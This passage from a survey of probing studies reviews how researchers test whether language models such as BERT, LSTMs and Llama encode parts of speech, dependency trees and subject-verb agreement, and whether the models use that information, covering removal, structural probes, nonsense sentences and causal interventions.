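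Deleting anything from a vector may do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second control, they gave the correct tags back to the model and retrained its output layer to see whether the tags alone could repair the damage.

Before any removal, BERT predicted the word correctly about 94% of the time:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
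|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can easily find phrase boundaries, but removing that information does not harm word prediction. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal across six properties, though six are too few to rule one out. They also warn against ranking properties by this damage, because the number of directions removed varies so much. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, for example, leaves little information of any kind.

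The 94% is high because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy was 57.0% before they removed any information. Removing information about the 12 coarse tags lowered it to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. The largest losses were for grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% for determiners and from 78.0% to 4.3% for conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns. In some sentences, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "a" to "final". One would expect this pattern if BERT used tag information to decide which kind of word fits a gap.

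### Doubts about removal

The method depends on removing information about the tags and little else. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe trained to maximize the margin between two classes may rely on other features even when the target feature would be enough by itself.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for the target property and one for something correlated with it. The two classes lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the first number separates them perfectly, with each point at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A probe that uses both numbers equally increases that distance to √2, or about 1.41, so training favours it. Removing the second probe's direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), which erases the correlated feature as well as the target property.

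Kumar and colleagues name amnesic probing as one of the affected methods, although their own experiments were on tasks such as sentiment classification. Determiners and conjunctions are among the most frequent words in English, so removing information about their tags from BERT may also remove information about frequency. Comparing with random directions would not reveal this.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment with more precise tools. When they also repeated the original method, they had to remove 765 directions for the 45 tags, compared with the 585 that Elazar and colleagues had removed. Word prediction accuracy fell to 14.6%, but removing as many random directions lowered it further, to 4.9%, so this result gave no evidence that BERT uses the tags.

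They then tried mean projection, which removes, for each tag, the direction from the average vector of all other words to the average vector of words with that tag. They also tried LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear probe could use. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 65.4% with mean projection and 71.0% with LEACE for the 45 tags, and to 86.9% and 90.2% for the 12 coarse tags. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 94%.

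The effect of parts of speech therefore remains but is much smaller, with a loss of 4 to 7 points instead of 32 for the coarse tags. The newer methods still don't fully resolve Kumar and colleagues' objection, because two groups of words with different tags also differ on average in anything correlated with the tag.

### Decoders and ambiguous words

Most of these experiments used ELMo or BERT, which compute a word's vector using the words on both sides of it, whereas a decoder uses only the word itself and those before it.

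In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) probed the decoder Llama-3-8B for the 17 universal part-of-speech tags. Accuracy was 88% from the starting vectors, which contain no context, and 92% from layer 30, so the model's layers removed about a third of the errors. This may underestimate the improvement, because the team represented each word by its first token, and in a decoder that token's vector contains no information about the rest of the word.

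They also split the layer-30 vectors into components with a sparse autoencoder. A probe on these components scored 88% on real tags and 54% on arbitrary ones, and the team concluded that word identity plays only a minor role. But a probe on the starting vectors, which contain no information beyond the token itself, also scored 88%, which contradicts that conclusion. The 34-point gap shows that words of the same class share something in these components, but not that the probe can tell "the drink" from "to drink". The team found that the components for verbs and nouns overlap on such pairs.

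Testing whether a model uses context requires words that occur as both nouns and verbs. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) selected 78 word forms, such as "walk", that occur at least ten times as each. It treats "walk" and "walking" as separate items because a model's starting vectors already distinguish them. Each form appears equally often as a noun and as a verb, so always assigning a form its usual tag would score 50%, which leaves far more room for improvement than ordinary text does.

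*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* tested whether decoders use part-of-speech information by following Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters through training. At 19 points, it measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to small changes along the directions a tag probe uses, and compared this with the sensitivity along directions for arbitrary tags. In the third layer of the larger model, the extra sensitivity for real tags had one clear peak early in training, then declined but stayed positive, so the model's predictions depend more on the real tag directions than on the arbitrary ones. As with removal, some of that dependence may come from features that correlate with the tags.

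## Phrase and dependency structure

A part of speech belongs to a single word, but syntactic structure concerns how words combine. Linguists describe this structure in two main ways. One groups words into constituents, which are phrases nested inside one another. A common analysis of "The dog has chased the cat from the room" is

[S [NP the dog] [VP has [VP chased [NP the cat] [PP from [NP the room]]]]]

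where S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and PP for prepositional phrase.

The other way links each word to one other word, its head. Linguists call these links dependencies, and the one word without a head is the root. Universal Dependencies (UD), the project behind the 17 broad part-of-speech tags, assigns these heads:

| Word | the | dog | has | chased | the | cat | from | the | room |
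|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | dog | chased | chased | (root) | cat | chased | room | room | chased |

The two descriptions overlap only partly. In the UD tree, grouping a word with everything that depends on it gives "the dog", "the cat", "from the room" and the whole sentence, which are all constituents. But no such group is exactly "chased the cat from the room", which the first analysis treats as a phrase. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of tree across the Penn Treebank in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*. They found 97% of the dependency groups in the constituency trees, but only 54% of the constituents in the dependency trees.

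Dependency annotators also disagree with one another. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) uses the sentence about the dog to contrast UD with a variant, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD). In SUD, the root is "has", "from" depends on "chased", and "room" depends on "from". UD links content words directly so that trees look alike across languages. Finnish expresses "from the room" as one word, "huoneesta", which depends on the verb in UD, just as "room" does in English. SUD makes words such as "has" and "from" heads because it aims to show how languages differ on the surface.

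Neither scheme is wrong, but the choice between them determines whether "room" depends directly on "chased". The number of words in the sentence, by contrast, is nine under any theory of grammar.

### Tree depth and top constituents

Two of the ten tasks by Conneau and colleagues concern the constituency tree of a whole sentence. In the tree-depth task, the probe predicts the number of levels, from 5 to 12, on the longest path from the top of the tree to a word. In the top-constituent task, it predicts the sequence of phrases directly below the sentence node. For example, the sequence for "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared." is an adverb phrase, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. The 19 most common sequences each form a class, and all others are grouped into a twentieth.

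Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so a probe could predict depth from the length encoded in a sentence vector, without information about structure. The team therefore sampled sentences so that depth and length were not correlated. One sampled sentence has 22 tokens but a depth of only 5, because it lists things side by side ("my past, my fears, and my thoughts"). On these sentences, a classifier given only the length did no better than one that always predicted the most common depth.

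| Accuracy (%) | Tree depth | Top constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest class | 17.9 | 5.0 |
| Sentence length alone | 18.1 | 9.3 |
| Word-bigram statistics | 24.6 | 53.0 |
| Averaged word vectors | 37.1 | 68.1 |
| Untrained BiLSTM-max | 46.2 | 71.8 |
| BiLSTM-max trained on translation into French | 51.7 | 81.9 |
| BiLSTM-max trained to write parse trees | 63.8 | 89.6 |
| Estimated human bound | 84.0 | 84.0 |

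Averaged word vectors do well on top constituents even though they don't encode word order. The team suspects that the vectors contain information about parts of speech, which helps identify the structure. For example, a question that opens with a phrase like "how long" must contain a question word and often has an auxiliary verb. Training on translation raised the score for top constituents by 10.1 points over the untrained score, but raised the score for depth by only 5.5.

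The encoder trained to produce parse trees beat the human bound on top constituents, as it did on subject number, because it had learned the mistakes of the parser that labelled the test data. It also beat the bound on tense and object number.

Tree depth is the exception among the five parser-based tasks, at 63.8% against 84.0%. Conneau and colleagues point out that identifying depth requires detail down to the deepest word, whereas identifying top constituents requires only the broad outline. One misplaced phrase can change the depth by a level and make the answer wrong. A probe cannot easily recover depth even from an encoder trained to output whole trees.

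### The structural probe

Depth and top constituents each reduce a tree to one label. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tests whether a model's word vectors contain the entire dependency tree. The method uses the distance between two words, measured as the number of steps between them in the tree. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an example from the accompanying blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four steps away in the tree, while "chef" is one step away. Given the distance between every pair of words, we can reconstruct the tree by linking the words that are one step apart.

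Let h_i and h_j be the model's vectors for words i and j. The probe is a matrix B, which stretches, rotates or drops parts of the vectors. Its predicted distance is

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²,

the squared length of the transformed difference. Training chooses B to minimise

Σ over sentences of (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |,

where n is the number of words in the sentence and d(i, j) is the number of steps between two words in the annotated tree. The same B has to work for every sentence.

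Take "Dogs often chase cats". The other three words all depend on "chase", so each is one step from it and two steps from the others. Suppose that the model's vectors have four numbers, and that B halves the first three and drops the fourth:

| Word | Model's vector | After applying B |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | (2, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| often | (0, 2, 0, 4) | (0, 1, 0) |
| chase | (0, 0, 0, 7) | (0, 0, 0) |
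| cats | (0, 0, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

In the model's own vectors, the closest pair is "dogs" and "cats", with a squared distance of 2² + 2² = 8. "Dogs" and "chase" are much further apart, at 2² + 6² = 40. The fourth number might encode some meaning that the two animals share. Applying B makes the squared distance 1 between "chase" and each other word, and 1² + 1² = 2 between any other pair, exactly as in the tree. The average error for the sentence falls from 15.75 to 0.

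The example also shows why squaring helps. With ordinary distances, "dogs", "often" and "cats" would each have to lie exactly opposite the other two, with "chase" in the middle, which is impossible for three points. Hewitt and Manning also found that squared distances worked better in practice.

To turn the distances into a tree, they linked the closest words first and skipped any link that would close a loop. They then measured the share of correct links, ignoring direction, which is called the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS). A second probe predicted each word's distance from the root using the squared length of its transformed vector.

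| Representation | Correct links, UUAS (%) | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's context-free vectors | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Weighted average of context-free vectors, nearer words counting more | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Untrained recurrent layer on context-free vectors | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

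BERT-large closes about 56% of the gap between the untrained network and a perfect score. Neighbouring words account for 48.9% of all links (first row). Even if the probe on BERT-large found all of these, it must also have found at least 66% of the links between words further apart. A matrix B that reduced the vectors to 64 or 128 dimensions did as well as a full-sized one, so the tree information fits in a small part of the space.

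The probe omits much of what a dependency tree contains. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that distances alone cannot show both whether two words are linked and the type and direction of the link. Its "polar probe" therefore also uses the angle between words to represent relations such as subject and object.

Linear probes can recover constituents too. Arps and colleagues used linear classifiers to predict how two adjacent words fit into a sentence's constituency tree from the words' vectors, then rebuilt the tree from these predictions. The rebuilt phrases reached an F1 score of 82.6 with RoBERTa, compared with 51.4 for a BERT with random layers. F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases found.

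Average scores don't show where probes fail. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested the structural and polar probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Both probes tended to link nearby words. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separating the subject and verb by three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For links ten levels down in a tree, the trained probes did about as well as distances between the model's unaltered vectors.

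### Sentences that make no sense

A probe can also use meaning instead of grammar to predict which words are linked. In normal text, for example, it can link "dog" to "chased" just because it associates the two words. To test for this, researchers use grammatical but meaningless sentences, like Noam Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously".

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on ordinary English and tested them on sentences in which invented words replaced many of the real ones. The invented words looked like English and had regular endings, so the original trees still applied. The team tested the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa with the structural probe and a "perceptron probe", which learns the same kind of matrix but is trained to predict the links instead of the distances.

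The perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points, though all three models still beat the baselines, BERT by 20.4 points. For the structural probe, the metric was the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. The baseline ignored the words and returned the most common tree shape for each sentence length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank by 77%. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a baseline that linked each word to the next.

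Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, but they make no claim about how much syntax the models represent. The probes were trained on normal sentences, where using meaning helps, and might do better if trained on nonsense sentences. The models may also represent the part of speech of invented words poorly, because those words were not in their training data.

In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) replaced each content word with a real word, rather than an invented one, that occurs elsewhere in the same grammatical role and with the same kinds of dependents. For example, a verb with an object was replaced by another verb that takes one. They did this in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian, and used a probe that predicts the direction and label of each link. The table shows how often the probe found the correct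 head.

| Model and language | Original text (%) | Drop on nonsense (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, English | 74.2 | 3.8 |
| Multilingual BERT, Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 |
| mGPT, English | 58.9 | 5.5 |
| mGPT, Arabic | 59.5 | 12.6 |

Multilingual BERT dropped by 3.2 to 4.4 points in the other three languages, and mGPT, a multilingual decoder, by 5.4 to 6.8. Both teams took their English sentences from the same treebank, so the difference between a drop of 15.4 points and one of about 4 or 5 suggests that unfamiliar words caused much of the earlier loss. The comparison is rough because the models, probes and measures differ. Some of the remaining drop may come from bad grammar, since the annotators judged only 78% of the English nonsense sentences grammatical.

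Diego-Simón and colleagues offer indirect support for this reading. In ordinary text, a word's predictability had little or no effect on whether the probes found its links, so unlikely words alone should not hurt the probes much. But *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) suggests that how a model encodes structure is not fully independent of plausibility. The study tested whether reading a sentence such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate" makes a model expect the same construction next.

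### The effect of the annotation scheme

Hewitt and Manning chose distances partly to avoid disputes about heads. They hoped that a model's vectors could differ from the annotations on prepositions or auxiliaries and still match the overall shape of the tree. Kulmizev and colleagues tested how far this holds by training the probe on the same texts annotated in UD and SUD. They used multilingual BERT and separate ELMo models for 13 languages, and combined the distance and depth probes to get directed trees.

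BERT fitted UD better than SUD by 3 points at layer 7 and by 4 points when the probe used a weighted average of all layers. The UD advantage was more than 10 points for Italian and Japanese, but in some layers BERT fitted SUD better for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish. The same model therefore scored differently depending on how the treebank was annotated.

Tree shape seems to explain much of the difference. SUD trees are taller because words such as "from" and "has" sit between content words in the tree. In Japanese, the average height is 4.40 under UD and 8.18 under SUD. In Korean, where neither scheme had a clear advantage, the averages are 3.86 and 4.07. Across the 13 languages, the increase in height from UD to SUD correlated with UD's advantage at 0.82.

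The probe's better results with UD do not establish that BERT's own syntax resembles UD. When the team fine-tuned BERT into a full parser, the parser found the correct head for 89.9% of words under UD and 89.6% under SUD, a difference that was not statistically significant. SUD trees are therefore no harder to learn in general. The probe may do better with UD because of how BERT arranges its vectors, or because the probe relies on distances, which become larger in taller trees.

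### Do better probe scores mean better grammar?

If structural probes measure how well a model represents syntax, models with higher probe scores should make better grammatical choices. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction on 32 open-weight models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. Of these, 21 were decoders (including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models), seven were encoders and four were encoder-decoders.

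Agarwal and colleagues measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, a benchmark published by Warstadt and colleagues in 2020. BLiMP has 67 test suites with 1,000 English minimal pairs each. One pair contrasts "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" with the same sentence containing "aggravates". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the suites into 13 phenomena.

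They trained three syntax probes on Penn Treebank sentences that an automatic parser had labelled with Universal Dependencies (UD). The first was the structural probe, and the second was the orthogonal structural probe, which restricts the structural probe's matrix to a rotation followed by a separate scaling of each dimension. The third, the head-word probe, picks each word's head and so captures the direction of each dependency. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they subtracted each word's starting vector from its vector at later layers. They then ran the probes on the acceptable BLiMP sentences, using each model's best layer, which was usually in the first half of the network.

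A correlation between probe scores and BLiMP accuracy could arise simply because some models have better vectors in general. The team therefore added a control probe for something other than syntax. For pairs of words with the same part of speech, it predicts the distance between their GloVe vectors, which are fixed word vectors that ignore context. They then fitted two regressions across the 32 models:

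accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × syntax score + error

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × syntax score + β₂ × control score + error

If syntax scores predict grammatical performance, β₁ should be clearly positive and remain so in the second regression.

| Probe | β₁ alone | p-value | Adjusted R² | β₁ with control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | 0.109 | 0.214 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 | 0.102 | 0.266 |
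| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 | −0.048 | 0.700 |

A β₁ of 0.133 means that a model whose UUAS is 10 points higher scores about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. None of the three probes significantly predicted overall accuracy at the 0.05 level, and the structural probe explained only about 5% of the differences between models.

Agarwal and colleagues then ran separate regressions for the 13 phenomena and corrected for the number of tests. Two of the 39 combinations of probe and phenomenon were significant. The structural probe (adjusted R² 0.268) and the orthogonal probe (adjusted R² 0.364) both predicted anaphor agreement, the matching of words like "himself" to the noun they refer to. They consider this probably spurious, because the control probe significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms (adjusted R² 0.299), even though that performance has nothing to do with distances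 between GloVe vectors.

That argument is weaker than it looks. The control probe did not predict anaphor agreement, and the syntax probes' effect on it remained when the control was added. However, the two successful probes are closely related, so they hardly count as independent confirmation, and the head-word probe showed no such effect.

Two finer tests also found no clear relationship between the probe's accuracy and the models' choices. For four difficult suites, the team identified a critical link, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate", and checked whether the probe found it in the same sentences where the model chose correctly. In three of the four suites, the two outcomes disagreed in about 40% to 60% of pairs for most models. The team also compared UUAS between the pairs each model got right and those it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 suites had at least five models with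 significantly higher scores for the pairs they got right.

### What a defender of structural probing can answer

Hewitt and Manning claimed that dependency trees are present in a model's vectors, not that probe scores rank models by their grammar. If all 32 models represented syntax well enough for BLiMP and differed mainly in their knowledge of particular words, their probe scores would not predict their accuracy, even if every model used syntax.

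The sample is also small. For the structural probe, the reported slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval for β₁ of roughly −0.04 to 0.30, so 10 extra points of UUAS could still go with 3 extra points on BLiMP. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

The critical-link test is hard to interpret because the rate of agreement between the probe and the model depends on how often each succeeds. If the probe finds the link in 90% of sentences and the model chooses correctly in 40%, the two can agree in at most 50%, even if the model never succeeds without the link. If their successes were unrelated, they would agree in 42%. A disagreement rate of around 50% can therefore fit either a strong connection or none.

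A defender of probing can also cite Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, who, according to Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, found that probe scores on multilingual BERT in 13 languages predicted how well the model would parse after fine-tuning. But parsing uses the same kind of labels as the probe, so this result is more useful for choosing a model to build a parser than for judging whether a model writes grammatically. For judging grammaticality, the 32-model study gives no reason to prefer a probe score to a direct test on minimal pairs.

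Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether models use the trees that probes find. They cite Tucker, Qian and Levy, who altered the information that syntactic probes had found in word vectors. The models' output sometimes changed as predicted, but not reliably across models and probes.

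## Subject-verb agreement

In English, a present-tense verb agrees with its subject in number, so checking agreement requires knowing the number of both words. "The key are on the table" is ungrammatical because "key" is singular and "are" is plural, although each word is a correct form on its own. A model could therefore represent the number of every noun and verb perfectly and still choose the wrong verb form.

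The hard part of agreement is finding the subject. The subject is often the noun just before the verb, so a model could do well by matching the verb's number to that of the most recent noun. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) distinguishes this shortcut from sensitivity to structure with sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Here "cabinet" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that has the opposite number from the subject.

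| Start of the sentence | Correct verb | Verb that copies the latest noun |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are |

Matching the verb to the most recent noun gives the right form in two of these four cases, and in none of those with an attractor. Matching it to the first noun would work in all four, so a good test also needs sentences where that rule fails. For example, "The toys of the boy" needs a plural verb next, but "The toys that the boy" needs a singular one, such as "likes". One of Linzen and colleagues' networks predicted the right form for all 40 phrases of the first kind and 37 of the 40 of the second.

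### Two ways to test for agreement

The simplest test uses the model's own predictions. The researcher gives it the start of a sentence and checks whether

P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet).

Random guessing would be right half the time. For an encoder such as BERT, the researcher hides the verb and compares the probabilities of its singular and plural forms in that position.

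The other test uses a probe to predict the subject's number from the model's vector at each word before the verb. At "keys", the probe can use the noun's own plural form, so its score there measures how well the vector encodes inflection. Because "cabinet" is singular and the subject is plural, the vector at "cabinet" has to contain information from an earlier word for the probe to succeed.

Subject-verb agreement lets researchers check a probe against the model's behaviour, which few of the properties discussed so far allow. A language model has to choose between "is" and "are" when it writes in the present tense, but it never has to state the depth of a parse tree. Researchers can compare the probe's prediction with the model's choice in the same sentence, and they can alter the model's encoding of grammatical number to see whether the choice changes.

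The two tests can give different results. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) studied a recurrent network that restored missing suffixes in Basque. Even when the network chose the wrong suffix, probes could often find the information needed to choose the right one.

### Early results from recurrent networks

Linzen and colleagues took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and labeled each by whether its verb was singular or plural. They trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to predict this label from the words before the verb. It was wrong in only 0.83% of the test sentences.

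That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a similar network that received only the common nouns, in order, had an error rate of just 4.2%. The full network's error rate was about 80% lower. The nouns-only network did much worse when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, with an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 5% to 7% for the full network. With four attractors, the full network's error rate rose to 17.6%.

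These networks had learned from labelled examples of verb number. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did much worse, with an overall error rate of 6.78%. A far larger Google language model, with about a billion parameters, chose the wrong verb form in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to teach a network agreement.

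Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) tuned their LSTMs carefully and reached a more favourable conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. On Linzen and colleagues' sentences, their language model performed almost as well as the network trained to predict verb number.

They also asked whether a model could choose the verb from meaning alone. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it might rely on the fact that dogs, not neighbourhoods, bark. To rule this out, they replaced each content word with a random word of the same part of speech and inflection. This produced sentences such as "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where the model has to prefer "finds" to "find". At least three words separated the two agreeing words in every test sentence.

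| Accuracy (%) | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, original sentences | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| LSTM, nonsense sentences | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| Statistics of five-word sequences, nonsense sentences | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |

Italian speakers who took the same test scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense, only 2 to 3 points above the LSTM. At least in Italian, then, the model's accuracy depends on meaning about as little as people's does.

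The English result is harder to interpret because the test had only 41 original English sentences, and they mixed subject-verb agreement with agreement between two joined verbs, as in the "shuttle" example. When the sentences became nonsense, accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell from 89.6% to 68.7%. Accuracy on joined verbs rose from 67.5% to 82.5%, because the replacement words were less ambiguous than originals such as "need", which can be a noun. This rise partly offset the fall, so the English average dropped only modestly. The Russian test contained no subject-verb pairs, only other kinds of number agreement.

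Ordinary text contains some attractors, and models may need them to learn that a verb agrees with its subject rather than with the nearest noun. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) trained transformers to change past-tense sentences to the present tense, using examples in which the subject was also the noun nearest the verb. On new sentences such as "My newt near the elephants ran", the transformers tended to make the verb agree with "elephants", as recurrent networks had done earlier.

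### Correcting the number in mid-sentence

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) probed Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM for the grammatical number of the main verb. Probes on the memory cell of its second layer averaged 91% accuracy across the words of sentences where the LSTM went on to choose the right verb, and 65% where it chose the wrong one.

The team then trained a separate probe for each position and tested it at every other position. A probe trained at the subject did poorly a few words later, while probes trained on the words in between worked well at one another's positions. The network apparently encodes number one way at the noun and another way between the noun and the verb. A researcher using only a probe trained at the noun could therefore wrongly conclude that the network had lost the number. When the network got the verb wrong, probe accuracy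 was already lower at the subject, before any attractor had appeared.

This suggested intervening just after the subject, so the researchers paused the LSTM there and applied their probes to its hidden state and memory cell. They computed the error between each probe's prediction and the true grammatical number, moved the state a small step in the direction that reduced this error, and let the network continue.

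Accuracy on the original sentences rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, removing a third of the errors. On nonsense sentences it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, removing a sixth. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", for example, the network had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but now gave "suggests" a clearly higher one. Its predictions for other words barely changed.

The correction relied on the right answer, so it isn't a way to improve a model in practice, but it is useful as evidence. Almost any damage to a network can lower its accuracy, but a small change is unlikely to raise it by accident. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a survey, treats such an improvement as evidence that the model had misrepresented the property, which is a stronger finding than that the property was present or used. Still, most of the errors remained, so either the change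 was often too weak or the network also relied on something the probes had missed.

### Erasing number from BERT

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) asked where in BERT the encoding of number matters. They hid the verb in Linzen and colleagues' sentences. Then, one layer at a time, they erased number from the vector of either the subject or the hidden verb, using the repeated linear removal that Elazar and colleagues had applied to parts of speech. They measured how often BERT still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

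| Layer | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost after erasing at the subject | 32 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Points lost after erasing at the hidden verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

About 68% of the subjects in this dataset are singular, so a 32-point drop in accuracy leaves BERT no better than always answering "singular". Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most 6 points at layer 0 and 1 point at other layers.

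The last four layers are an unusually clear example of a property that can be decoded but is not used. The subject's number could be decoded with probes almost perfectly at the subject's position in every layer. From layer 9 onwards, erasing the number from that position did not affect the verb, because the information had already moved elsewhere.

A zero in the table can also occur because BERT can recover erased information from other words in later layers. By layer 7, probes could find nearly all the number information at the hidden verb too, yet erasing it there had no effect, since it was still available elsewhere in the sentence. An intervention with no effect therefore doesn't prove that the information is unused.

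The team blocked attention between positions to trace how information about the subject reaches the verb. When the hidden verb could not attend to the subject, accuracy fell by only about 10 points. When no word could attend to the subject, it fell by up to 40 points. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words.

They also found that nouns and verbs encode number in different directions. Erasing the verbs' number directions from the subject had little effect, as did erasing the nouns' directions from the hidden verb. The main result is therefore less likely to come from general damage caused by the erasure, a common worry about this method. Because the directions differ, a probe trained on nouns can fail on verbs even though BERT encodes number in both.

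### Reversing number in BERT

Erasing a property can at most reduce a model to guessing. If an intervention makes the model consistently choose the wrong verb form, general damage is a poor explanation. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) tried to cause such errors in BERT.

They first trained a series of linear probes to find k perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_k that separate singular from plural subjects. If λⱼ is a vector's coordinate along direction bⱼ, the altered vector is

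h̃ = h − α (λ₁b₁ + … + λ_k b_k).

If a coordinate is 3, α = 1 changes it to 0, which erases the information it held, and α = 2 flips it to −3. The strongest results came with eight directions and α = 5, which changes 3 to −12. That is four times as far from zero, so these vectors may lie outside the range that BERT normally produces.

The test sentences all had a relative clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire is happy". BERT gave the right form of "be" a higher probability than the wrong form in 91.7% of them. After the researchers altered the vectors of all words at layer 8, the wrong form had the higher probability in 84.6%. The result held across 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting weights.

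Altering only the subject's vector at layer 8 had a much weaker effect, and BERT was still right in 57.5% of cases. This average combines two kinds of sentence. In sentences like "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows the number of the main verb, and altering the subject alone in any layer up to the sixth brought accuracy close to zero. In sentences like "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also agrees with "author", so it is singular too. Altering the subject had no effect in these sentences, even when "admires" was altered with it, because the information had spread to other positions.

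In layers 10 to 12, directions found at the subject had no effect at any position where the researchers applied them. Directions found at the hidden verb had a strong effect, reducing accuracy to 7.6% at layer 12. This fits Lasri and colleagues' finding that information about number has reached the verb by these layers and is encoded differently there.

To check for side effects, Hao and Linzen also altered the vectors of words other than nouns and verbs along the number directions, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. Altering the same vectors along eight random directions increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 53. The check provides less evidence about nouns, whose vectors could hold other information along the same directions.

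Earlier interventions on agreement had changed accuracy by at most 35 points. The larger effect supports the claim that BERT chooses verb forms mainly from a linear encoding of number, at least in sentences with this simple pattern.

### From English to Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used activation patching to study agreement in Gemma 2B, a decoder from Google. They ran the model on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They copied one component's output from the first run into the second and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between two verb forms, such as "has" and "have".

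In English, one attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect on agreement. It writes the subject's number into the vector at the last word before the verb, mostly along a single direction. A neuron in the same layer's feed-forward step responds to this signal. Positive values make plural verbs more likely, and negative values favour singular ones. The same head also had the largest effect in Spanish.

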